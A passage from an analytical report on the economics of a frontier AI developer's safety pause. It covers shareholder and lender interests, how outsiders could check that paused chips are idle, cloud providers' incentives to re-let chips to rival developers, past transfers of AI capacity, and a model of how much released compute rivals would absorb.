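This reply is correct, but the forgone income can be larger than the rent. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of GPUs rose by about 30% in early 2026. Suppose a developer had reserved its 50,000 chips at $3.85 an hour each before such a rise took the market price to $5. It would owe $1.7 billion a year in rent but could sublet the chips for $2.2 billion, all of which it would forgo by leaving them idle. If the supplier refused to allow subletting, the developer could usually still earn money by using the chips to serve customers. So shareholders would usually have a fair complaint about idle chips, but a much weaker one about chips that the developer had moved to inference.

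But they would have little power to act on it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would cost its employees money, since many of them presumably own shares.

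Existing lenders care mainly about being paid. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. These lenders lose nothing if Anthropic leaves the chips idle but keeps paying. New lenders would look harder at whether revenue could survive the pause.

### Checking that idle chips are idle

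Electricity use is probably easiest for outsiders to check. Colossus 1 has about 300 megawatts for 220,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 50,000 busy GPUs need about 68 megawatts. If the developer switched them off, the site's power meter would clearly show the drop. It would also show whether the cloud provider had quietly started using the chips itself.

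Epoch AI already uses power to estimate how many chips a company has. It converted the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI was running. A similar method could confirm that a whole site had been switched off, but it would miss a few thousand chips in a building shared with other customers. Chips left on but idle also use some power, so the developer would make checking easier by turning them off completely.

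To confirm that a developer has moved its chips to serving customers or to safety research, an auditor would need records of which jobs ran on which machines and how much data passed between them, because a power meter cannot distinguish training from inference. Large training runs keep thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, which looks quite different from answering users' questions. Smaller experiments are harder to tell apart from ordinary inference. The auditor would also need a full list of the developer's contracts and bills, because a company could leave one cluster idle and train on another.

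Neither of OpenAI's posts about its pause mentions an outside check that training had stopped. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in the breach, not whether training had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic also wants verification, but in its August post it asked for this only in slowdowns that the whole industry agrees on, and described its own pause as an internal decision.

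## What each cloud provider would gain by supplying a rival

A provider that takes chips back from a pausing developer, or that may run them while the developer isn't using them, can rent them to a competing frontier developer, rent them to ordinary businesses, use them for its own AI work, or leave them switched off. Renting them to a competitor directly helps a rival, and so does using them for the provider's own AI work if the provider trains frontier models.

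### Four uses for released chips

A frontier developer is an attractive customer because it pays high prices and places very large orders. Google's contract with SpaceX comes to roughly $11.50 per GPU per hour, more than twice the $5 in the example of 50,000 idle chips, although SpaceX's chips are presumably newer and do more work in an hour. One developer can also fill a whole cluster under a single contract, and it can use the fast network between the chips, which most businesses don't need.

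The main difficulty is contract length. A provider whose original customer may want its chips back in six months cannot promise them to anyone else for five years. But Anthropic has signed short-term contracts, which shows that frontier developers accept them when chips are scarce.

Ordinary businesses rent chips too, but a provider may earn more by running an AI model for them and charging for its output, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Bedrock's operating margin was about 55% in early 2026. When a business uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon collects a fee for the chips and a share of the revenue, and together these earn it considerably more than renting the chips out wholesale. But Amazon bears the risk that demand will fall short, because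 nobody has promised a minimum payment.

Amazon's sales to businesses can still help a rival, because its Bedrock service also offers OpenAI's models. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, many customers would probably switch to those models. Amazon could run them on the chips that had been running Claude, so OpenAI would gain revenue without using any of its own chips.

A provider that uses the chips itself collects no rent, but it may spend less on renting chips elsewhere or finish a model sooner. Leaving the chips off makes sense mainly when the original customer is still paying and has exclusive rights, or will return within weeks.

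The type of chip limits which customers a provider can supply. Nvidia's GPUs run nearly every developer's software, so a provider can pass them to almost anyone. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips suit fewer customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that adapting a model to run on Trainium typically takes days. Moving a whole training programme presumably takes much longer, and a rival might not bother for six months of extra compute.

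### Two payments for the same chips

Renting out the same 50,000 chips for six months at $5 an hour each would bring in $1.1 billion. This example uses an invented figure of $0.8 billion for what the chips, the building and the interest on the provider's loans cost over that time, whether or not the chips run. Electricity for busy chips would add only about $24 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the table leaves it out.

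| What happens | From the pausing developer | From a new customer | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, chips stay off | $1.1 billion | None | $0.3 billion |
| Developer pays, provider re-lets and keeps everything | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Developer pays, provider re-lets and credits it with half the new rent | $0.55 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.85 billion |
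| Developer has cancelled, chips stay off | None | None | Loss of $0.8 billion |
| Developer has cancelled, provider re-lets | None | $1.1 billion | $0.3 billion |

A new customer brings in the same $1.1 billion whether or not the pausing developer is still paying. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer's payments let the provider profit even from idle chips, so it can afford to leave them off. If the developer has cancelled, the provider loses money every month until it finds another customer.

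A provider can collect both payments only if the contract lets it run the chips for others and gives the pausing developer no credit. If the developer has exclusive use, the provider needs its consent. The developer might give it, because keeping the chips from a rival would mean forgoing a saving. In the table, with half the new rent credited to its account, the developer saves $550 million and the provider earns $550 million more than it would on idle chips.

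Debts and leases make it harder for cloud providers to leave space idle. Fortune (2026) reported a Moody's estimate that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, had signed about $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. When these leases start, the companies will owe rent whether or not they have customers for the space.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft could pass Anthropic's chips to OpenAI without signing a new contract, because it already owes OpenAI compute. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put OpenAI's outstanding orders at 2.5 times the annual revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. They also report that a year-long pause in building data centres has left Microsoft dependent on capacity rented from smaller providers at higher cost. Any GPUs that Anthropic gave up could fill OpenAI's existing orders or replace some of this rented capacity.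 Microsoft also uses more compute for its own AI work, including model training, than Amazon does.

Microsoft's financial ties are also mostly to OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, though later fundraising will have diluted that stake. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft's financial ties to Anthropic are much smaller. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, enough to buy a little over 1% of the company at the valuations of the time.

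Amazon has a better reason to keep the chips in use for Anthropic. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. If Anthropic stopped only its development work, Amazon could offer to run Claude for more customers on the Trainium chips that Anthropic had been using for training, which would leave none of them for competing developers. Trainium suits this work, Amazon would earn its high Bedrock margin, and Anthropic would get revenue from chips it was already paying for.

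If Anthropic withdrew its products, Amazon's best alternative would probably be OpenAI, which by February 2026 had committed to spend $138 billion on Amazon's cloud, some of it on Trainium chips. Because OpenAI had already planned to use these unusual chips, they would not be much of an obstacle.

A pause could also hold up money that Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity, according to Zinner. Google has offered up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in other compute agreements. Anthropic has usually exceeded such targets, but it would presumably miss them if it withdrew its products, and Google could then defer the money. With less cash to pay for idle chips, Anthropic would have more reason to give them up.

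### Google and SpaceX

Google is the provider most likely to use released chips itself. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so its researchers could use Anthropic's with little adjustment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call Google "the ultimate supply-constrained business" and doubt that it is building enough to satisfy both its own researchers and its cloud customers. Google also rents GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, which is consistent with a shortage. With Anthropic's TPUs, it could train more or end that rental.

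Google's cloud customers would also want the released TPUs. Google Cloud had $462.3 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Part of that is Anthropic's own commitment and part is for hardware, so not all of it comes from other customers waiting for chips. Still, Google would leave few, if any, TPUs idle for lack of demand.

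If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use all the chips to train xAI's Grok models, but it would then have no rent to replace Anthropic's payments, which come to about $37 billion a year at the full rate. Very few other customers could pay that much. SpaceX would need thousands of separate contracts with ordinary businesses to make up the difference, and it does not have the sales force or software of a general cloud company such as Amazon. It would probably keep some of the chips and offer the rest to another frontier developer, in which case Anthropic's rivals, including xAI, would get nearly all of them.

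### Oracle

Oracle matters less if Anthropic pauses than if OpenAI does. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in its 2025 financial year. Oracle borrowed heavily to build the data centres, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise another $45 billion to $50 billion that year from lenders and shareholders.

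Oracle also has fewer alternatives than the other providers. It trains no frontier model, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that it had practically no business selling the output of AI models, which is where Amazon earns its best margins. Oracle's cloud profits had already disappointed investors. If OpenAI paused but kept paying, Oracle could leave the machines off and still meet its debts. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would need new tenants quickly, and only other frontier developers and the largest technology companies could rent on that scale. Oracle would then have a stronger motive than any of the other four providers to supply OpenAI's rivals, even though it gains nothing from one developer winning rather than another.

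### Whether shareholders would hold back

A provider that owns part of the pausing developer would seem to have a reason not to help that developer's competitors. Fortune (2026) named Amazon and Google as the likely biggest winners among Anthropic's early investors, and listed Microsoft and Nvidia among its other backers. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic. Amazon's stake is close to its 12% limit, which has prevented $6.2 billion of Amazon's older loans to Anthropic from converting into shares.

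Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are worth far more than a few months of compute rental. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before it went public. If that is rounded to $1 trillion, Google's stake is worth $140 billion and Amazon's $120 billion. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on its Anthropic shares, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year.

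But the same providers also own shares in Anthropic's rivals, or are rivals themselves. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, which would buy about 6% of the company. If re-letting Anthropic's chips moves some value from Anthropic to the rival that uses them, each provider would lose and gain the amounts shown in the table for every dollar moved.

| Provider and rival | Loss on Anthropic | Gain on the rival | Net effect |
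|---|---|---|---|
| Google, if Gemini benefits | 14 cents | $1.00 | Gain of 86 cents |
| SpaceX, if Grok benefits | No known stake | $1.00 | Gain of $1.00 |
| Microsoft, if OpenAI benefits | About 1 cent | Up to 27 cents | Gain of up to 26 cents |
| Amazon, if OpenAI benefits | 12 cents | Up to 6 cents | Loss of 6 to 12 cents |

Google would lose by helping Gemini only if Anthropic lost about seven dollars for every dollar that Gemini gained. That could happen if fiercer competition cut prices for everyone, but it seems unlikely to result from one transfer of chips. Microsoft would gain on its shares as well as on the rent. Amazon is the only one of the four providers whose shareholdings give it a reason to refuse.

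Even Amazon might rent Anthropic's capacity to OpenAI. If OpenAI paid the same rate as Anthropic does, Amazon would collect about $5.5 billion over six months. A shift of $46 billion to $92 billion in value from Anthropic to OpenAI, roughly 5% to 9% of Anthropic's total, would cancel that out. A large transfer of chips at a critical moment might cause such a shift. But the pause would already have lowered Anthropic's value, so Amazon would need to count only the further loss caused by supplying its chips. If OpenAI could rent similar chips from Oracle or SpaceX, Amazon would prevent very little of that loss by refusing.

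Future business with Anthropic probably gives Amazon and Google a stronger reason for restraint. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, and a provider that used a safety pause to supply Anthropic's competitors might lose the next one. That risk would discourage a provider from breaking an understanding with Anthropic, though perhaps not from renting out chips that Anthropic had freely given up.

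### Guarantors that pay if the tenant stops

Chip makers have promised to cover some of the losses if a developer stops paying, which gives them an interest in what happens to the developer's chips. For example, Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, gave a $29 billion guarantee on TPUs leased to Anthropic. Epoch AI explains that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation, and that companies with longer records and steadier income can reassure them. *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, by Campbell and Pau, describes the guarantee as a risky way for Broadcom to sell more chips.

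If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or sell the machines, and would want to recover as much as possible. Cape Fear Advisors points out that no public filing gives a resale price for used TPUs. Google would be an obvious buyer, since it can use them straight away.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards a five-year TPU lease worth $125.2 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest", and that some defaults could make much of its lease debt fall due at once. A developer that ran short of money during a long pause could therefore lose control of its chips suddenly. Broadcom also has ties to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Apollo (2026), an investment firm financing the TPUs,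 announced that the same programme would supply chips to both developers.

Nvidia's largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, is for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. Nvidia (2026) announced that the site would use only Nvidia chips and that OpenAI would lease it for 20 years. The guarantee covers the value of the buildings, and Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent. Before Nvidia owes anything, SB Energy must try to re-let the site at the same price and then try to sell it, according to Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026). Hardly any new tenant except a frontier developer or a very large cloud company could fill a site with 4.25 gigawatts of computing.

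This guarantee will not affect a pause in 2027. It takes effect only once the financing, land, power and chip orders are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). Nvidia expects the first building to be ready in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028 (Peddie, *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*). By the end of October Nvidia was also discussing a guarantee for a data centre that the cloud company Nscale is developing for Anthropic (Dina, *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*, 2026), so it may soon have money at risk on both developers.

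Nvidia has reasons both to favour and to oppose re-letting. It takes a share of what some cloud companies earn from renting out its chips, so it loses income when those chips are idle. After a default, it would want a new tenant as soon as possible. But Nvidia earns most of its money by selling new chips, and a rival that rents 50,000 GPUs from a pausing developer's provider may order fewer new ones. While the pausing developer keeps paying, Nvidia might do best if the old chips stayed off and the rival had to buy its own.

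## Cases in which AI capacity changed hands

No safety pause has released much computing capacity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, and neither company appears to have given up any chips because of them. But AI companies have given up capacity for commercial reasons several times since 2024, and a new US rule is taking some away from Chinese companies. These cases give some idea of how quickly a new user takes over the capacity, and how often that user is a competing developer.

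| Who gave it up | What | Who took it | How long it took | Price per GPU per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | About 325,000 GPUs, from May 2026 | Anthropic | About two months | About $5.30 |
| SpaceX | About 110,000 GPUs, from October 2026 | Google | About four months from signing | About $11.50 |
| Anthropic | About 50,000 H200 chips | Nobody yet, as far as is known | On offer for early 2027 | $5 asked |
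| Microsoft | About two gigawatts of planned data centres, 2024 and 2025 | Google, Meta, Oracle and Amazon | Months | Not public |
| OpenAI | Planned capacity in Texas and Norway, 2026 | Microsoft | Weeks in Texas | Not public |
| Chinese AI companies | Remote use of advanced chips in Southeast Asia | Perhaps American developers | Too early to tell | Not public |

### SpaceX rents out its own data centres

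xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models, but Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take the whole site. By mid-June the deal had grown to about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft of its prospectus, the company told investors that the capacity would build up during May and June at a reduced fee. A competitor therefore took over several hundred thousand chips in about two months. The full fee of $1.25 billion a month works out at about $5.30 per GPU per hour.

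Accounts differ on why SpaceX rented out the chips. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described them as unused capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to use the site for Grok and failed. Its engineers ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site's network was ageing, and its chips came from several Nvidia generations.

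These faults matter most for training, because one slow chip or connection delays every other chip in the run. They affect inference less, because each request needs only a small group of chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 for inference, while SpaceX prepared Colossus II, which has a single generation of chips, for its own training. A rival can therefore use capacity that is unsuitable for frontier training.

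In its prospectus, SpaceX described the arrangement more favorably, writing that it had enough capacity for its own models as well as for Anthropic. A company about to sell shares would prefer to describe the rental as a strategy. But both accounts could be true, since SpaceX was already training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

In this respect, the case probably understates how much rivals would want the chips from a pause. SpaceX gave up a site it had trouble using, whereas a developer that stopped frontier training would idle some of its best clusters. Those clusters would have fast networks and matching chips, so a competitor could train on them.

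Google's contract with SpaceX runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and could bring SpaceX about $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. A Google spokesperson called it "bridge capacity" for a platform where businesses run AI agents. So Google too appears to have rented the chips mainly to serve customers, although the deal may free more of its own chips for research.

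Reflection AI, a smaller developer that makes open-source models, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for a cluster at Colossus II to use for training. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) noted that Reflection was still training its models and that more compute could help it compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reflection wants to become a frontier developer, and SpaceX also rents compute to two companies that already are.

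In a case similar to SpaceX's, Anthropic and Meta were in talks in July over a $10 billion data-centre lease, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

SpaceX's later conduct looks more like a pause, because the company has been cutting back some of its own AI work while renting chips to rivals. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) connects the growth of the rental business with Musk's sidelining of projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. According to a Chinese commentary, *Anthropic要跑？* (凤凰网, 2026), Musk renamed a chat group of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August and told some of them to justify their GPU use every week. The commentary also reports that SpaceX closed its AI companion project in September and broke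 up the 60-person Imagine team in November.

But none of this stopped frontier training. Musk said in August that training Grok might eventually take only about 10% of SpaceX's compute, but the amount of training could still grow, because he plans to have about 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Ten per cent of that would be 1.3 gigawatts, compared with the 1.7 gigawatts that SpaceX had for all purposes in September 2026.

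The motive also differs from that of a safety pause. Musk told the engineers that revenue per GPU mattered more than a model's test scores, so the high rents were a reason to cut internal projects. SpaceX could find tenants before deciding what to give up. A developer that halts training after an alarming test result has no tenant lined up, and its provider may hear about the halt when everyone else does.

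### Anthropic hands back 50,000 chips

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease with SpaceX on about 50,000 H200s, an older type of Nvidia chip. SpaceX was already looking for new tenants for early 2027, at about $5 per GPU per hour. That was about 23% below the market rate of $6.53, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on SpaceX's rental business (Parekh 2026).

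These figures come from press accounts of the SemiAnalysis report, which is not public. Neither company has confirmed them, and Anthropic's reason is unclear, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) pointed out. The timing is also slightly odd, because Anthropic cannot give notice on its main SpaceX agreements before January, and notice takes 90 days. If the H200s do become available early in the year, presumably this cluster had its own end date or the companies agreed on an early return.

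SpaceX's asking price suggests that it would rather lease the chips quickly than wait for the best offer. Over one year, a customer paying $5 from the start brings in as much as one paying $6.53 who starts nearly three months later. A company that expected to find a customer at the full market rate within a few weeks would have little reason to offer such a discount, unless it was the usual discount for a large lease.

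The 23% discount may have been ordinary for a block of 50,000 chips. SpaceX had been charging smaller customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. The $5 asking price is also close to the $5.30 that Anthropic paid on average under the first version of its contract, so SpaceX would lose very little by replacing Anthropic with a tenant at that price.

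By the end of November the press had not reported a new tenant, so the case does not yet show who takes returned chips. It is good evidence that a provider offers them promptly, since this one did so before the chips were free.

This case also differs from a pause because Anthropic's total demand for compute is still growing. Anthropic is receiving large amounts of new capacity from Google, Amazon and others, and it probably moved the work from the H200s to other chips. In a pause its demand would fall, and a provider would have to fill the gap with growth in other customers' demand.

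A much larger return of compute may follow. On 11 November, users on X claimed that Anthropic had told analysts it would not keep its SpaceX contracts beyond mid-2027. Anthropic has not confirmed this. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back, but that he expected the opposite.

Musk has since said that Google wants to rent more and that Anthropic may want another ten gigawatts, but he has an interest in making his chips sound popular. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, provided better evidence on 18 November, when he said at a conference that he would rent from SpaceX if it had capacity to offer. The two companies had reportedly discussed a deal that summer. Microsoft could use such chips to supply OpenAI.

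Few companies can rent compute on this scale, and according to the 凤凰网 commentary, those that need the most are also best able to build their own data centres. Their demand for rented compute could drop once those data centres open.

### Sites that had no chips yet

Microsoft gave up much of its planned capacity in 2024 and 2025, but most of what it gave up was land, buildings and power without chips. In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of data-centre projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. Google had taken over some of the capacity outside the United States, and Meta had taken over some inside it. Oracle and Amazon took other sites.

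TD Cowen attributed the halt largely to Microsoft's decision not to support further training by OpenAI. The case has limited relevance to a pause because OpenAI itself did not slow down. It had already begun to use Oracle's data centres, and its reported $300 billion contract with Oracle followed in 2025. Oracle, one of the companies that picked up Microsoft's sites, was therefore building for the same developer, though not necessarily on those sites.

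The halt left Microsoft short of capacity, and a developer that gave up sites during a pause would risk the same shortage when it wanted to resume.

OpenAI has also withdrawn from sites. In March 2026 it and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, and within weeks Microsoft agreed to lease the expansion from the site's developer, Crusoe. Microsoft also took capacity near Narvik in northern Norway. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it would be an early customer of a data centre there, built by the cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker.

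Neither withdrawal was related to safety. In Texas, the parties had struggled to agree on financing, and OpenAI's needs had changed. Because Microsoft already owes OpenAI a large amount of compute, some of the capacity OpenAI gave up may return to it through Microsoft.

Both cases show strong competition for sites with power, but a site gives a rival no compute until someone equips it. SpaceX's prospectus cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data centre into operation, starting from an empty field. SpaceX opened its first cluster at Colossus, in an old factory, in 122 days, and its first at Colossus II in 91. These figures come from a company that was advertising its own speed, but the range is still useful. Chips that are already running can change hands in weeks, but if a developer gave up an empty site at the start of a six-month pause, most rivals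 could not run chips there before the pause ended.

### A rule against Chinese customers

By late November 2026 the US Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. These companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres even where export controls kept them from buying the same chips for use in China. If they have to stop renting, the data centres' owners will need new customers.

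SemiAnalysis expects the rule to make more chips available in the United States as suppliers redirect them from Asia. Parekh names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that could benefit in the short term. Suppliers could most easily redirect chips that have not yet shipped. American developers could also rent chips already installed in Asia, although these would be less useful for work that needs to run near their other clusters.

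This case is closer to a pause than the commercial cases are in one important respect. The Chinese companies have to stop using capacity they still want, rather than giving up chips because they have found better ones or because a site doesn't suit them. Their demand cannot simply move to another American-supplied cluster, so if the chips are quickly back in use, the new users must come from elsewhere.

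So far there is only a forecast. Data centre owners may also find new tenants more easily than they would in a pause, because the rule has no end date, so they can offer long leases.

### Softer prices in late 2026

Rents for AI chips have fallen from their peaks, which suggests that new tenants are becoming somewhat harder to find. SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, to the $10 to $12 that large customers were already paying. Ornn, a company that tracks completed rental deals, recorded falls in the rents of three types of Nvidia chip by 24 November:

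| Chip | Fall in rent | Since |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 24% | Mid-October |
| H200 | 16% | Early November |
| B200 | About 9% | Early November |

These are large changes for a few weeks, but they followed a steep rise. Renting a B200 still cost 48% more than it had three months earlier, in late August, so the market has plenty of customers, even if the most recent ones are negotiating lower prices.

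Cluster size also matters. Musk said on 28 November that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs and still rising for the large, well-connected ones that developers use for training. His statement alone is weak evidence because he sells large clusters, but SpaceX's reported price cuts were for smaller clusters, which fits his account.

If he is right, a provider with idle training clusters from a pausing developer would have a reason to keep them whole. The market would be weakest for small lots of chips and strongest for large blocks, where the customers are mostly frontier developers and the companies that supply them.

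Supply will grow quickly in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips that year, up from 16.3 million in 2026. SpaceX plans to add about ten gigawatts and to rent out roughly half of its total. It would then need tenants for about 6.5 gigawatts, more than twice the total capacity it expects to have at the end of 2026. If Anthropic returned chips in mid-2027, SpaceX would therefore have to find tenants for them as well as for its newer chips. SemiAnalysis cites the expected supply of new chips as one reason SpaceX is so keen to re-let old ones now.

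### Who the takers were

Every company known to have taken the capacity in these cases either trains AI models or supplies a company that does. This supports the premise that providers will deal with competing frontier developers. The strongest evidence is the SpaceX case, in which a frontier developer's parent company supplied two of the developer's main rivals.

The pattern is probably less complete than it looks, because the public record favours large or quick transfers and those to famous companies. A contract for 300,000 GPUs makes headlines and moves share prices, while a provider that rents 2,000 chips to a bank has no reason to announce it. Providers also do not publicise idle machines.

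A more serious weakness is that in most of the cases, the company that gave up capacity kept computing elsewhere. Anthropic kept adding chips from other suppliers, OpenAI moved much of its growth to Oracle, and SpaceX continued to train Grok at a better site. A company that moves takes up chips elsewhere as it frees them, so there is no reason for the market as a whole to have spare chips. If a large developer actually stopped, the market would have more chips available than before, and the developer's provider might have to accept a lower price or wait longer for a new customer.

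If one developer paused, its compute would probably go to new tenants after a delay and at a discount, as long as compute stays as scarce as it was in 2026. Notice periods like the one in SpaceX's contract would cover much of the delay. If Anthropic gave notice in January, SpaceX would have 90 days to find the next tenant while Anthropic was still paying, and SpaceX has already looked for a new tenant for its H200s before they were free.

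## How much faster rivals would advance

If OpenAI took over a cluster that Anthropic had given up, it might order fewer chips elsewhere and end up with little more compute than before. The gain to rivals therefore depends on how the whole chip market adjusts, as well as on who takes over the cluster.

Climate economists deal with the same problem. When one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the fraction of the original saving that the extra burning cancels. The equivalent for chips is the displacement rate, which is the increase in other customers' use divided by the capacity released.

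### The displacement rate

Suppose a developer releases R chips and the rental price falls by x per cent. For each 1% fall in price, other customers rent d more chips, and suppliers switch off or decide not to build s chips. Together these responses must account for all the released chips:

R = dx + sx

Other customers' use rises by dx, so the displacement rate, L, is

L = dx / R = d / (d + s)

For example, if d is 100,000 and s is 50,000, a release of 600,000 chips lowers the price by 4%. Other customers then rent 400,000 more chips and suppliers provide 200,000 fewer, so L is two-thirds.

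Over a few months the stock of chips is almost fixed, so s is close to zero and L is close to 1. An owner that has already bought its chips will run them as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity, which was only about 2% of the rent in the example of 50,000 chips. Construction also responds slowly. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in an advanced stage of construction for delivery in 2027. Most are more than half finished, and few owners would abandon them because one customer had paused.

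A shortage has the same effect: if customers are already waiting at the current price, they take the released chips without any fall in price, and L is 1. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The fall in rents since October suggests that fewer customers are waiting now.

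Over several years suppliers can adjust, and L falls. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, put Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. If Anthropic gave up that growth early enough, chip makers could plan to make fewer chips, and other customers would get only part of what it gave up. The change might be hard to notice because supply is growing so fast. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

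Nobody seems to have measured d or s for AI chips, but there are signs that d is large. Axios noted that usage was rising faster than the cost of computing was falling, so total spending kept climbing. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, noted that Anthropic's prices per token had fallen by 49% since late August, even as rents for B200 chips rose. This evidence is imperfect because better models also attract more customers at any given price. If d is four times s, L is still 0.8 after suppliers have adjusted.

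### The rival share

Banks, drug companies and other customers that don't train frontier models will account for some of the added use. The rival share is the fraction that goes to competing frontier developers, and a natural first estimate of it is the share of the world's compute they already use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates five American developers' compute for research, training and inference in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each type of chip to this unit by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100.

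| Developer | H100-equivalents in December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

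The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, which is Epoch AI's figure if new chips take three months to install. If they take six months, the total is 12 million, and the five developers' combined share rises from 38% to about half.

The four developers other than Anthropic had 4.9 million H100-equivalents, between 33% and 46% of the compute used by everyone except Anthropic. If released chips spread in proportion to existing use, these four rivals would get the same share of them.

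Frontier developers would probably take more than a proportional share of the released compute. Patel (2026) estimated in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for Anthropic and OpenAI. He expects them to take half by the end of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects this because they can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt.

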